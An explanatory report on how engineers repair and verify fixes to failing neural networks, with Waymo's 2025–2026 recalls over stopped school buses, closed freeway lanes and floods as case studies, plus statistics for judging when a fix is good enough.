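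Training on one kind of damaged picture can improve results on others. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on pictures with Gaussian noise, in which each pixel shifts by a random amount, and then tested it on several kinds of damage. This table gives its average accuracy over five levels of severity, before compression:

| Damage to the picture | Ordinary training | Training with Gaussian noise |
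| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Shot noise, as in low light | 38.7% | 67.5% |
| Impulse noise (stray pixels) | 38.0% | 66.4% |
| Blur, as through frosted glass | 26.4% | 39.4% |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Reduced contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |

The network handled the two unfamiliar kinds of noise about as well as the one it had trained on. All three change individual pixels more or less independently. Fog and reduced contrast affect the whole picture smoothly, and the training made the network worse at handling them. It may have taught the network to ignore fine detail and rely on large differences in brightness, which fog removes. Similarly, training against worst-case changes reduced accuracy on a set of small photographs from 85% to 55% at the most severe loss of contrast. An engineer who repairs a detector for grainy night pictures should therefore also test it in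 fog.

Larger networks and datasets can reduce a class of errors without anyone repairing it directly. In the watermark test by Li and colleagues, the widely used network lost 26.7 points of accuracy. A large transformer trained on the same pictures lost 6.2 points, and an even larger one trained on them by a different method lost 3.5. The smallest loss was 3.1 points, in a network that had first been trained on 3.6 billion other pictures.

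More data is not always enough, because a larger collection can contain the same false cue. Two huge collections of web pictures also included cartons with watermarks, and networks trained on them still made the mistake to some extent. Another network, first trained on 3.6 billion pictures, relied less on watermarks to recognise cartons, but misleading backgrounds lowered its score by 10.4 points, compared with 5.4 for a network of the same design trained only on ImageNet.

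Li and colleagues also developed a repair that dealt with several cues at once. It trains a separate final layer on each kind of altered picture, such as pictures with swapped backgrounds, and another layer sets the weight each one gets. On the vehicle pictures, the losses fell to 2.1 points for unusual backgrounds, 2.7 for unusual objects and 5.9 for both, while usual accuracy was still 96.7%. Engineers have to know what kinds of cue to alter, but they don't have to label the cues in each picture.

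Adding transformer layers also made a Go network less vulnerable to attack. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on the same million human games, one purely convolutional and one that also had transformer layers. Both then played 720 games against the original attacker, starting from positions that already contained a ring. The attacker beat the convolutional network in 70.4% of games and the one with transformer layers in 23.9%.

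But Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, and doing so could make a large difference. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained lost only 2.5% of games to the original attacker in one test, but 78% to an attacker trained against it, even though the transformer was examining many more positions per move in the second case. KataGo moved to transformer networks in August 2026, according to its training log. These networks are stronger than its earlier ones, but the log contains nothing about rings, and nobody appears to have published a test of whether the weakness remains.

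These experiments suggest when a repair will carry over. New kinds of noise disturbed the pictures in much the same way as the noise used in training, and the best repairs for the vehicle pictures made both false cues useless at once. But the new rings in Go differed from the examples in ways that training had not covered, and an attacker was searching for those differences.

A repair that fails only against a determined attacker could still prevent most of the accidents it targets, because other road users do not search for a car's weaknesses. But a large fleet drives far enough to meet many unusual situations by chance. Engineers can prepare by searching for variations themselves, though this search is usually the part of the work that takes the most resources. In the nine rounds of Go training, producing the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to beat them. Tseng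 and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully, but they have not shown this.

### Proving that a whole region is correct

Formal verification proves that a network gives the required answer for every input in a region, instead of relying on examples. This is easy for the one-unit detector with the constant of −0.85. The score rises with both contrast and height, so among all pedestrians with contrast of at least 0.2 and height of at least 0.5, the one exactly at both limits has the lowest score. That score is 0.05, which proves that the car brakes for all of them. If the engineer lowers the contrast limit to 0.1, the lowest score is −0.15, so the proof fails and the check identifies the fainter pedestrian whom the repair had missed.

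Larger networks are harder to analyze because each on-off pattern of their units has its own formula, and 300 units could have up to 2^300 patterns. Solvers can rule out many patterns at once, and researchers have used them to prove safety rules for aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about this size. Ford and colleagues point out that for larger networks, finding the exact distance to the nearest error is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

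A proof also covers only the region that engineers specify, and a failure class may extend beyond it. REASSURE, one of the methods that You et al. compared, fits its patch to the region around a failing input where a single formula applies. In the two-unit detector, the missed pedestrians with contrast 0.2 and 0.3 are in different regions, because unit B is on for one and unit A for the other. After a patch to the first pedestrian's region, the car would still fail to brake for the second.

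Describing the region to be verified is often the main obstacle. The collision-avoidance networks take five physical quantities, such as the distance to the other aircraft, so engineers can write down exactly which situations a rule covers. They can also specify every picture that differs from a given photograph by at most a set amount per pixel. But no one can write down the pixel values of every pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk. In a driving system, verification is therefore better suited to a small network that receives distances and speeds than to the detector that processes camera images.

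## Two robotaxi fixes that did not end the failures

Waymo's cars went on making two dangerous mistakes after the company had updated its whole fleet to prevent each one. They drove past school buses that had stopped for children, and they drove into freeway lanes closed for construction. Waymo has explained the early failures in some detail, but much less is public about the later ones. The original faults may have survived the updates, or different faults may have caused similar failures.

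### How the cars came to pass stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached a school bus from a side street while students were getting off. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended its stop arm, a folding stop sign on the driver's side. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus near the students and continued past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a news report. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week by then, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

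Waymo gave its explanation in December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which a manufacturer reports a recall. Its software already had features to stop a car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. Afterwards, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car forward to clear the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

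On this account, the failure came from combining an old feature with a new prediction method. Engineers who tested either one alone might have found nothing wrong. The new predictions may even have been more accurate on average, because the fleet spends very little of its time waiting at stopped school buses.

The first event that Waymo traced to this fault also happened on 22 September. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had folded back its stop arm. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring. The form gives no location, so it is unclear whether this was the Atlanta incident. In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that its cars were passing school buses more often and identified the cause. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to issue a correction without waiting for the next regular release.

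The correction reached all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software makes the cars prioritise staying still for a school bus with active signals over getting out of another vehicle's way. Waymo did not say whether it had also changed the predictions that made cars appear to be blocking the bus. The release included other improvements to how the cars behave around school buses, but Waymo did not describe them.

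Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 driving systems. It owned all the cars and had already updated them, so the filing recorded the fix and required no further work. Waymo told NHTSA that the fault had caused no collisions and that it knew of 12 related traffic citations, dated 25 September to 14 November.

### More violations in Austin

Most of the public evidence about what happened next comes from Austin, Texas, where school buses have cameras that record vehicles passing the stop arm. On 20 November the Austin school district wrote to Waymo about 19 violations since the start of the school year. According to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*, the district said five of them happened after Waymo wrote to it on 5 November that software updates were in place.

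Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November and the cars involved may still have had the old software. The total of 19 is more informative, because Waymo had linked only 12 citations to the fault it found, so at least seven of the district's violations were not among them. Some of these may not have led to citations by then, and others may have had a different cause that the fix would not have corrected.

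The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. On 24 November, the director of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had stopped or planned to stop driving at those times, whether it had a suitable fix, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). When Waymo announced the recall on 5 December, it said that it believed the recent software fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

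By then the district had already counted another citation. The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers* quotes a spokesperson's statement to CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th of the school year as of 1 December. School Transportation News reported that the district's total had reached 24 violations by mid-January.

### The car that stopped and asked

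The best-documented of these later violations happened at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. A bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, and three cars with human drivers then passed the bus on its own side of the road.

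The Waymo's software sent the company's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited for an answer, another human driver passed the bus. A remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The car behind the Waymo followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and nobody crashed.

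All the affected cars had received the November software eight weeks earlier, so this car almost certainly had it. The fault described in the recall may not have played any part, because the remote worker's wrong answer is enough to explain why the car moved off. But the software was also partly at fault. The car had stopped in front of a bus with flashing lights and extended arms, and the software still needed help to decide whether the signals were active. It then acted on the worker's answer, even though the car's own camera images should have shown that the answer was wrong.

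The NTSB has not explained why the worker answered "No" or described what the worker could see. If the picture arrived late or showed the bus from a poor angle, Waymo would need to change the equipment. If the picture was clear, the remedy might be better training, or a rule that a car waits whenever its cameras detect an extended stop arm, regardless of what the remote worker answers. The agency was still investigating the probable cause of this event and of similar ones in Austin, including one two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, the safety engineer who reconstructed the Cruise crash, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

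### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first school bus investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. In a recall query, the agency examines whether the remedy for an earlier recall was adequate. The agency may then demand a new or wider recall, but opening a query does not mean it has found that the remedy failed.

NHTSA said it opened the query because "a majority" of the incidents identified in its first investigation happened after 17 November 2025, the date on which Waymo said every car had the fix. The agency will also look for the causes of those later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

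The size of that majority is not public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) found that NHTSA had marked both the number of incidents Waymo reported and the total as confidential. The only visible count is eight citations from the Austin district. Nobody has explained why that is fewer than the 19 violations the district had documented by November 2025. Atlanta's public schools add six more violations.

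### Why most of the known bus incidents came after the fix

The most obvious explanation is that the fix was incomplete, but most incidents could also have come after it because that period was longer and the fleet was larger. The faulty software was released in mid-September, about nine weeks before 17 November. NHTSA opened its query almost a year after 17 November, and roughly 35 school weeks passed in between. If nearly all the earlier incidents fell in the first nine weeks and the later ones were spread evenly, the weekly number could have dropped by almost three-quarters and most incidents would still have come after the fix. NHTSA estimated the fleet at 2,000 cars in October 2025, and Waymo's recalls of November 2026 covered 4,488, so the number of incidents per car could have fallen even further.

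In its defence, Waymo said in November 2026 that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". Bot Mutiny quotes this statement, and *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports the same claim. If the incidents had also stopped by early March, all the incidents after the fix would have happened in about 12 school weeks. To outnumber those of the nine weeks before the fix, they would have had to continue at three-quarters of the old weekly rate or more. The November software would then have achieved little, and some later change would explain why the incidents stopped.

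Austin's figures suggest a larger early improvement than that. The district documented 19 violations in about 13 weeks of school up to 20 November and five more in the following eight weeks, which included holidays. But Austin is only one city, and the national total is confidential. The absence of citations since March is encouraging, especially if Austin's buses still have the cameras that caught violations in the autumn, but it doesn't rule out incidents that nobody recorded.

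Better reporting probably accounts for some of the later incidents. Koopman points out that most reports came from Austin because of the cameras, while those from Atlanta depended on someone seeing the car. After the first news stories, parents and bus drivers had more reason to watch for Waymos and complain, which could raise the number of reports from other cities. But the Austin cameras were recording both before and after the fix, so publicity is a poor explanation for the violations there.

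Another possibility is that a later software release introduced a new fault, as the August release had. Waymo's cars always receive the latest release, so cars involved in incidents a few months apart were probably running different versions. However, there is no public evidence that a later release did this.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter dated 3 December, asked Waymo for much of the evidence needed to choose between these explanations. The agency wanted the software version in each incident, any role remote staff had played, and the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which would show whether the cars were failing less often per encounter. It also asked Waymo to explain each decision that broke the law, with video alongside the paths the software had predicted for other road users and the path it had planned for the car.

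With those records, investigators could sort the incidents by cause. If the software had classified the car as blocking the bus, they would suspect the November correction. If the software had missed the stop arm or followed a wrong answer from remote staff, the car might have passed the bus even if that correction worked perfectly. Li, Evtimov and colleagues saw something similar when their networks stopped relying on one false cue but still relied on another.

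A neural network may have contributed to the original fault, since Waymo uses networks to predict what other road users will do. But Waymo did not say in the recall form whether the prediction method it changed was a network, or whether the feature that moved the car out of the way was programmed by engineers or learned. The form's space for describing the cause is blank. Koopman would expect a system built on end-to-end machine learning to have trouble with rare situations that have their own rules, such as a stop sign attached to a bus. Koopman offers this as a possibility for other companies to consider and does not claim that it caused Waymo's incidents.

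### Freeway closures

The second case began in Phoenix in April 2026, when Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs and entered planned freeway construction zones. A month later, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones separating the open lane from lanes under construction and entered the closed lanes. Waymo described the case in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed on 2 July.

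This table includes the later entries, which come from press accounts of Waymo's November filing:

| Date in 2026 | Entries into closed lanes | Waymo's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 April | 1 | None described |
| 19 April | 5 | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures |
| 18 May | 7 | Restricted freeway driving again, then installed new software from 16 to 29 June |
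| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | Stopped freeway rides nationwide by 18 November |

The 13 spring entries may not be a complete list, because Waymo's safety committee considered "these and other events" in May. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that a Waymo drove a San Francisco couple through a construction zone at a dangerous speed that month while police chased it.

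Waymo said the spring entries into construction zones happened because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It did not say how many of the entries each reason explained. The two faults need different repairs. If a car recognises a closure but swerves into it to avoid something else, the software's priorities need to change, but that change would not help a car that never recognises the closure.

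The July recall covered 3,871 driving systems and addressed both reasons. The new software was meant to recognise freeway construction zones better, give them priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved how it identified planned closures in advance and allowed remote staff to do more if a car entered one. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June every car that could operate without a driver had the new software.

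The eight entries followed, starting on 1 October. On 6 November Waymo changed the software again to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing Wilkins quotes. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes marked with cones.

California's freeway ban took effect two days later, on 11 November. The ban also followed the highway patrol incident, in which the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

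Waymo filed a new recall for closed lanes on 19 November, covering 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that Waymo was still developing the remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. A second recall on the same day dealt with police officers and other emergency workers directing traffic by hand. Waymo had completed the update for that recall on 6 November.

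### Whether the autumn closures had the same cause

The public accounts don't establish why cars entered closed lanes in the autumn. Wilkins quotes official wording about Waymo's vehicles "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. This resembles one of the two reasons from the spring, but cars can fail to recognise a closure for many reasons. For example, a car might miss a sign at a ramp, or it might detect every cone and still treat the gap between two of them as a way through.

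A narrow correction in April could have left such a gap. The April entries involved planned closures and signs at ramps, and Waymo responded with operational measures that improved its cars' awareness of closures. In May, the cars entered from the lane alongside the closure, through the cones. Better information about which ramps were closed might have prevented the April entries but not the May ones. Waymo did not describe the April measures in enough detail to confirm this.

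A new release is a less plausible explanation here than in the school bus case. Waymo listed the affected systems as dating from March 2022, so it was not attributing the spring entries to one recent change. But the July recall covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system, while the November recall also covers the sixth. If some of the autumn entries involved sixth-generation cars, differences between the two generations could be part of the problem. The press accounts don't give each car's generation.

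More freeway driving could also have produced more entries. The 13 in the spring fell within 38 days and the 11 in the autumn within 40, which are similar rates. But the risk per mile could have fallen or risen, because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring period and has not published its freeway mileage for either period. The accounts also mention no entries between the end of June and 1 October. Perhaps there were none, or perhaps Waymo began its list on 1 October for some other reason.

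The counts may also overstate how many different layouts confused the cars. The 13 spring entries happened on only three days, and cars on the road at the same time run much the same software. If one car misreads the cones at a closure, the next will probably misread them too, so seven entries on 18 May might reflect only one or two unfamiliar layouts. Repeated entries still endanger the people working there, but because the error repeats, Waymo could have protected later cars if the first entry had triggered an immediate warning to the fleet.

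Road agencies or contractors may also have contributed, by announcing a closure late or leaving a gap between cones that would confuse human drivers too. The filings contain no evidence of either. Even if this happened, cars that carry passengers at freeway speed have to cope with badly marked roadworks, and California requires Waymo to show that its cars can before they return.

### Waymo's case that its cars are safe

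Waymo reported no collisions from either the school bus fault or the closed-lane entries, but the recall over hand signals followed a collision. A Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then briefly obstructed the officer. The company called the November recalls "standard steps" in checking and improving its software.

In its broader defence, Waymo says that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers. A driver can pass many stopped school buses without hitting anyone, so this figure can be correct even if the cars break this law too often. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record of school bus violations was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers, but does not show the calculation. Waymo considered human violation rates before deciding on the recall and has maintained that its cars did better. Outsiders can't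 check either claim without knowing how many buses the cars encountered.

A reader replied to Koopman that it might be worth accepting cars that do worse in a few rare situations if they are much safer overall and save many lives. This is a reasonable argument against taking the whole fleet off the road, but it is less persuasive against the Austin district's request, which would have kept the cars parked only for about eight hours on school days.

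Koopman also questions how much a record built over many miles applies to the current software. Waymo says its cars began passing school buses only after the August 2025 release. If so, the 100 million miles they had driven by July were on software without that fault.

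## Deciding whether a fix is good enough

After engineers change a system that failed, someone at the company, and sometimes a regulator, has to approve its return to service. The person at the company should write down what counts as good enough before seeing any results, because a company with idle cars will be tempted to accept whatever the new software achieves.

A hypothetical taxi company's cars have driven into flooded lanes on fast roads, and its engineers have retrained the network that detects water. The company will let the cars back onto those roads once it can show that they enter fewer than one in 1,000 of the flooded lanes they meet.

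### From replay to monitored release

Engineers start with the checks that need the fewest resources and leave any that could hurt someone until last. If they retrain the network again between checks, they have to start over, because the network may now fail a check it passed before.

Engineers first replay the original event. The old software should drive into the water again, and the new software should not. But a network can pass this test by memorizing that one recording.

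The next check uses variants of the original event that were not used in the repair, such as shallower water, street lights reflected in it, or a lorry driving through ahead. Someone outside the repair team should choose them and keep them hidden until the repair is finished. If engineers retrain on a variant that the system failed, they can no longer use it as a test and need a new one. The choice of variants still depends on someone's judgment of what resembles the original event, which can miss differences that affect the network. The new rings that beat KataGo looked much like the old ones to people.

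Engineers then test the new version on every past failure on file, including those with other causes. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a related test, in which Waymo engineers run each candidate release through simulated scenarios, some carried over from earlier releases, and score the results for collisions and serious injuries. That score would not reflect a car illegally passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. A file of past failures also can't include kinds of failure that haven't happened yet.

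Engineers also need to look for regressions in ordinary driving. The retrained detector might mistake wet asphalt for deep water and brake hard in light rain. The negative flip rate counts such errors but gives a needless slowdown the same weight as a missed pedestrian, so the approver should look at the worst errors individually. Tests can easily miss rare regressions. If one ordinary scene in 10,000 now goes wrong, a test set of 5,000 scenes has a 61% chance of containing no such scene.

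On a closed course, engineers can flood a lane and drive cars at it. This can reveal problems that a simulator leaves out, such as spray on the lens, but engineers can build only a few layouts. The company can then send a few cars without passengers onto public roads, though this still puts other road users at risk. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Waymo returned its cars to San Antonio's roads this way in May 2026, after a flood there.

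Finally, the company releases the software to part of the fleet, after setting down in writing how many failures will stop the release. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes monitoring after release as a way to check that the cars still meet the standards the approval relied on. Monitoring can miss failures that cause no crash or complaint, and a flood fix released in a dry month won't be tested until it rains. The company also needs a safe way to withdraw the release. Going back to the old software brings back the old fault, so the company might also have to keep the cars off fast roads in wet weather.

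### How many clean encounters are enough

Suppose a car has the same chance, p, of entering the water each time it meets a flooded lane, and the encounters are independent. The chance of n clean encounters in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean encounters, the invented company can claim a failure rate below about 1 in 100. To claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 clean encounters. If its cars meet one flooded lane every 10,000 miles, that takes about 30 million miles.

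If one car enters the water during the trial, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the company needs about 4,700 encounters with no second failure. It should decide in advance how many failures it will allow and how long the trial will last. Otherwise it could keep extending the trial until the result happened to meet its target.

A fix that meets the target can still fail the trial. If the true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, the chance of 3,000 encounters without a failure is only 22%. At 1 in 30,000, the chance is 90%. A company that wants to be likely to pass therefore needs either a fix much better than the target or a longer trial that allows a few failures.

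Real encounters are seldom independent. Ten cars that reach the same flooded underpass in one afternoon will probably all do the same thing, as Waymo's cars may have done at the freeway closures. If all 3,000 encounters came in such groups of ten, they would count as only about 300 independent ones, and the bound would be 1 in 100. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines whether assuming independence makes reliability claims too optimistic. An approver can reduce the problem by counting each flooded place once per storm.

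### Comparing the record before and after

Once the fix is in service, the company will want to know whether it helped. These are invented figures for a fleet that grew after the fix:

| | Before the fix | After the fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miles driven | 40 million | 150 million |
| Flooded lanes met | 4,000 | 15,000 |
| Flooded lanes entered | 12 | 15 |
| Failures per 1,000 encounters | 3 | 1 |

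The rate of failures per encounter fell by two-thirds after the fix, even though more cars drove into floods after it than before. Luck is an unlikely explanation. If the fix had done nothing, the period before it, with 4,000 of the 19,000 encounters, should have had about 5.7 of the 27 failures. It had 12, and chance alone would produce 12 or more only about 0.5% of the time.

The size of the improvement is less certain. The ratio of the two rates is 1/3, and multiplying and dividing it by a factor gives an approximate 95% range:

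factor = exp(1.96 × √(1/12 + 1/15)) ≈ 2.14

The ratio therefore probably lies between 0.16 and 0.71, so the fix probably cut the failure rate by 29% to 84%. The company has good evidence of an improvement but has not met its target, because with 15 failures in 15,000 encounters, the upper bound on the failure rate is still about 1.5 per 1,000.

Failures per mile would have been a worse measure of the fix than failures per encounter, because the rate per mile also depends on how often the cars encounter flooded lanes. Suppose the period after the fix had been dry, and in 150 million miles the cars had encountered only 4,000 flooded lanes and entered 12 of them. Failures per million miles would have fallen from 0.30 to 0.08, even though the cars handled flooded lanes as badly as before. This is why NHTSA asked Waymo how often its cars had encountered stopped school buses.

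The company should not rely only on the car's software to count encounters with flooded lanes, because the software would leave out every one it failed to recognise. The company can also have people check a sample of recordings, or compare the cars' routes with the road agencies' lists of closures.

### What the old record is worth after retraining

Because retraining changes the weights, test results for the old version are evidence about a different network. Developers can still reasonably argue for keeping some of that evidence. If a car's brakes and their software haven't changed, their test results still apply. Engineers can also run both versions of the network on the same recorded scenes. If the two versions plan differently in only 1,000 of a million scenes, people can examine those 1,000. The argument for keeping old results is strongest when the fix is a rule added outside the network,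 because the car behaves exactly as it did before whenever the rule is inactive.

A weaker argument is that the new version comes from the same careful process and everyone is confident that it is no worse. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out what such confidence is worth. Suppose the old version fails in a known share of encounters, p, and an assessor is confident to degree c that the new version is no worse. In the worst case that fits these two beliefs, the new version fails as often as the old one with probability c, and otherwise fails every time:

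worst-case expected failure rate = 1 − (1 − p) × c

If the old version fails to brake for one pedestrian in 1,000 and the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the worst-case failure probability is 1 − 0.999 × 0.99, or about 1 in 91. The remaining 1% of doubt makes this about eleven times the old failure rate. After the new version handles 100 encounters without a failure, the same worst-case reasoning gives about 1 in 960, because software that failed every time could not have passed them. A short test of the new version can therefore add a lot to a long record from the old one, provided the test covers the situations in which the new version might be worse.

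Littlewood and colleagues also warn against assessing a new version by starting with the range of failure rates that seemed plausible for the old one and updating it with new tests. The result can be too optimistic even if the new version is certainly better, although the method looks cautious.

In a hypothetical case, the old version is equally likely to be perfect or to fail once in 100 encounters. The new version is perfect if the old one was, and otherwise fails once in 500. The new version then passes 500 tests. An assessor who still assumed that a flawed version fails once in 100 encounters would almost rule out a flaw and expect about one failure in 15,000 encounters. The correct figure is about one in 1,900, because a flaw that causes one failure in 500 encounters can easily cause none in 500 tests.

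### What standards and regulators ask for

Several engineering standards cover changes after a failure, though they are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them. ISO 21448 (2022) covers vehicle hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design can't handle the situation. Developers who follow it must identify the condition that triggered the hazard, assess the risk, change the function or restrict its use, and test again. They must also keep looking for unknown triggers once the vehicles are in service. *Risk Management Core* (2023), which draws on this standard, concludes that developers need explicit criteria for when a risk becomes unreasonable.

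ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles, including how to handle training data and keep the safety argument valid during operation. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO reviews after three years, so its review would be due at the end of 2027.

UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. After a failure, the developer has to find which claim in the argument was false and what else depended on it. If the false claim was "the car stops for deep water", the developer can try to make it true by retraining the network, or can keep the cars indoors during storms. The second fix replaces the claim with "the car does not encounter deep water", which needs its own evidence.

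Waymo has its own procedure for approving releases. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favaro et al. (2026) propose criteria for deciding whether an automated driving system is ready to deploy. They say the criteria work only in a company with suitable safety management. Outsiders find such management harder to check than a test score.

European rules give approvers only a broad standard for safety. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping and the EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline. Only the EU rules tie that comparison to the conditions in which the system operates. The review finds it unclear how either would deal with matters beyond accident statistics.

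In the United States, NHTSA does not have to approve a recall fix before the cars return to the road. The manufacturer must describe the remedy and then send eight quarterly and three annual progress reports. This lets companies repair cars quickly, but the regulator may not learn that a fix was inadequate until there are more failures.

Regulators control medical devices more tightly before release. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new submission when a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has also let the FDA approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes in advance, and the agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024. The plan describes the expected changes, how the manufacturer will retrain and test the software, and what could go wrong. If a network misses bleeds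 on scans from a new type of scanner, and the approved plan covers retraining for new scanners, the manufacturer can follow the plan without another submission. The plan usually won't cover a repair for a failure that nobody anticipated. The EU's AI Act similarly does not treat changes as substantial modifications if the provider planned them and had them assessed at the start.

### Tighter limits when there is no fix yet

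On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* reported that the flood swept the car into a creek in San Antonio.

Waymo tightened its operating limits the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 driving systems. Waymo left the form's space for the cause blank and wrote that it was still developing the final remedy. NHTSA replied on 11 May, in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that Waymo had to file an amended report describing the remedy.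 The Next Web blames the lack of a rule telling the car to stop for water. That would explain what the car did, but Waymo's filing does not confirm it.

Tighter limits are a sensible response when nobody understands the cause. Waymo could apply them within hours, and because they don't alter the network, they can't introduce regressions in its decisions. But they work only if the company can predict where the hazard will appear.

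A month later, on 20 May, Waymo failed to predict flooding in Atlanta. A storm flooded streets before the National Weather Service had issued a flash flood advisory, which was one of the signals Waymo used. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (AJC, 2026) reported that one car needed recovery and that water held up "a handful" of others. One of the newspaper's videographers was in a Waymo that got stuck three times, and twice a customer service agent had to reverse it out. Waymo did not answer when the newspaper asked how a car would respond to a flood with another cause, such as a burst water main.

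The videographer said the Atlanta car once drove into a flooded road at normal speed, whereas the San Antonio car had detected the water and slowed. If that account is right, the Atlanta car may not have detected the water at all, or may have judged it shallow. In that case, a rule that makes cars stop for detected floodwater would have prevented the San Antonio failure but not the Atlanta one. The recall also covered only higher-speed roads, and some of the Atlanta problems occurred in a church car park and on city streets.

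Waymo then widened the restriction, pausing service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio. By November it was acting earlier. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026), an entry in an incident database, reported that Waymo reduced its San Francisco Bay Area fleet before a storm on 18 November, but one car still blocked a flooded junction and another broke down before the company paused service at about 11 a.m. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported that Waymo paused service again from 4 a.m. on 23 November, this time because of forecasts of storms and exceptionally high tides.

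These pauses keep cars out of the water, but they provide little evidence about whether the software has improved, because fewer cars encounter a flood. A period without incidents can be the result of dry weather rather than a successful fix. A company that restricts its cars should therefore also state what evidence would justify lifting the restriction, and collect it on a closed course or in simulation.

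### The cost of keeping a system out of service

Waymo resumed service in Atlanta within about a week. Amy Witherite, a personal injury lawyer, called this premature and argued that companies should have to demonstrate safe performance in bad weather before using public streets, AJC reported. That is a fair requirement for driving in bad weather. It is less convincing for dry days if the company can reliably stop its cars before the weather changes, but Waymo had not always managed to do so in Atlanta.

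Keeping the cars parked can also lead to injuries, because many passengers will travel some other way. The videographer in Atlanta finished the journey in an Uber with a human driver. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles and a robotaxi fleet has one. If a fleet that drives two million miles a week stops, and people drive all those miles instead, the pause causes six extra injury crashes a week. Stopping only during heavy rain, for 5% of the miles, causes 0.3. The flood fault would have to cause more than six injury crashes a week to justify the full pause, and more than 0.3 to justify the limited one.

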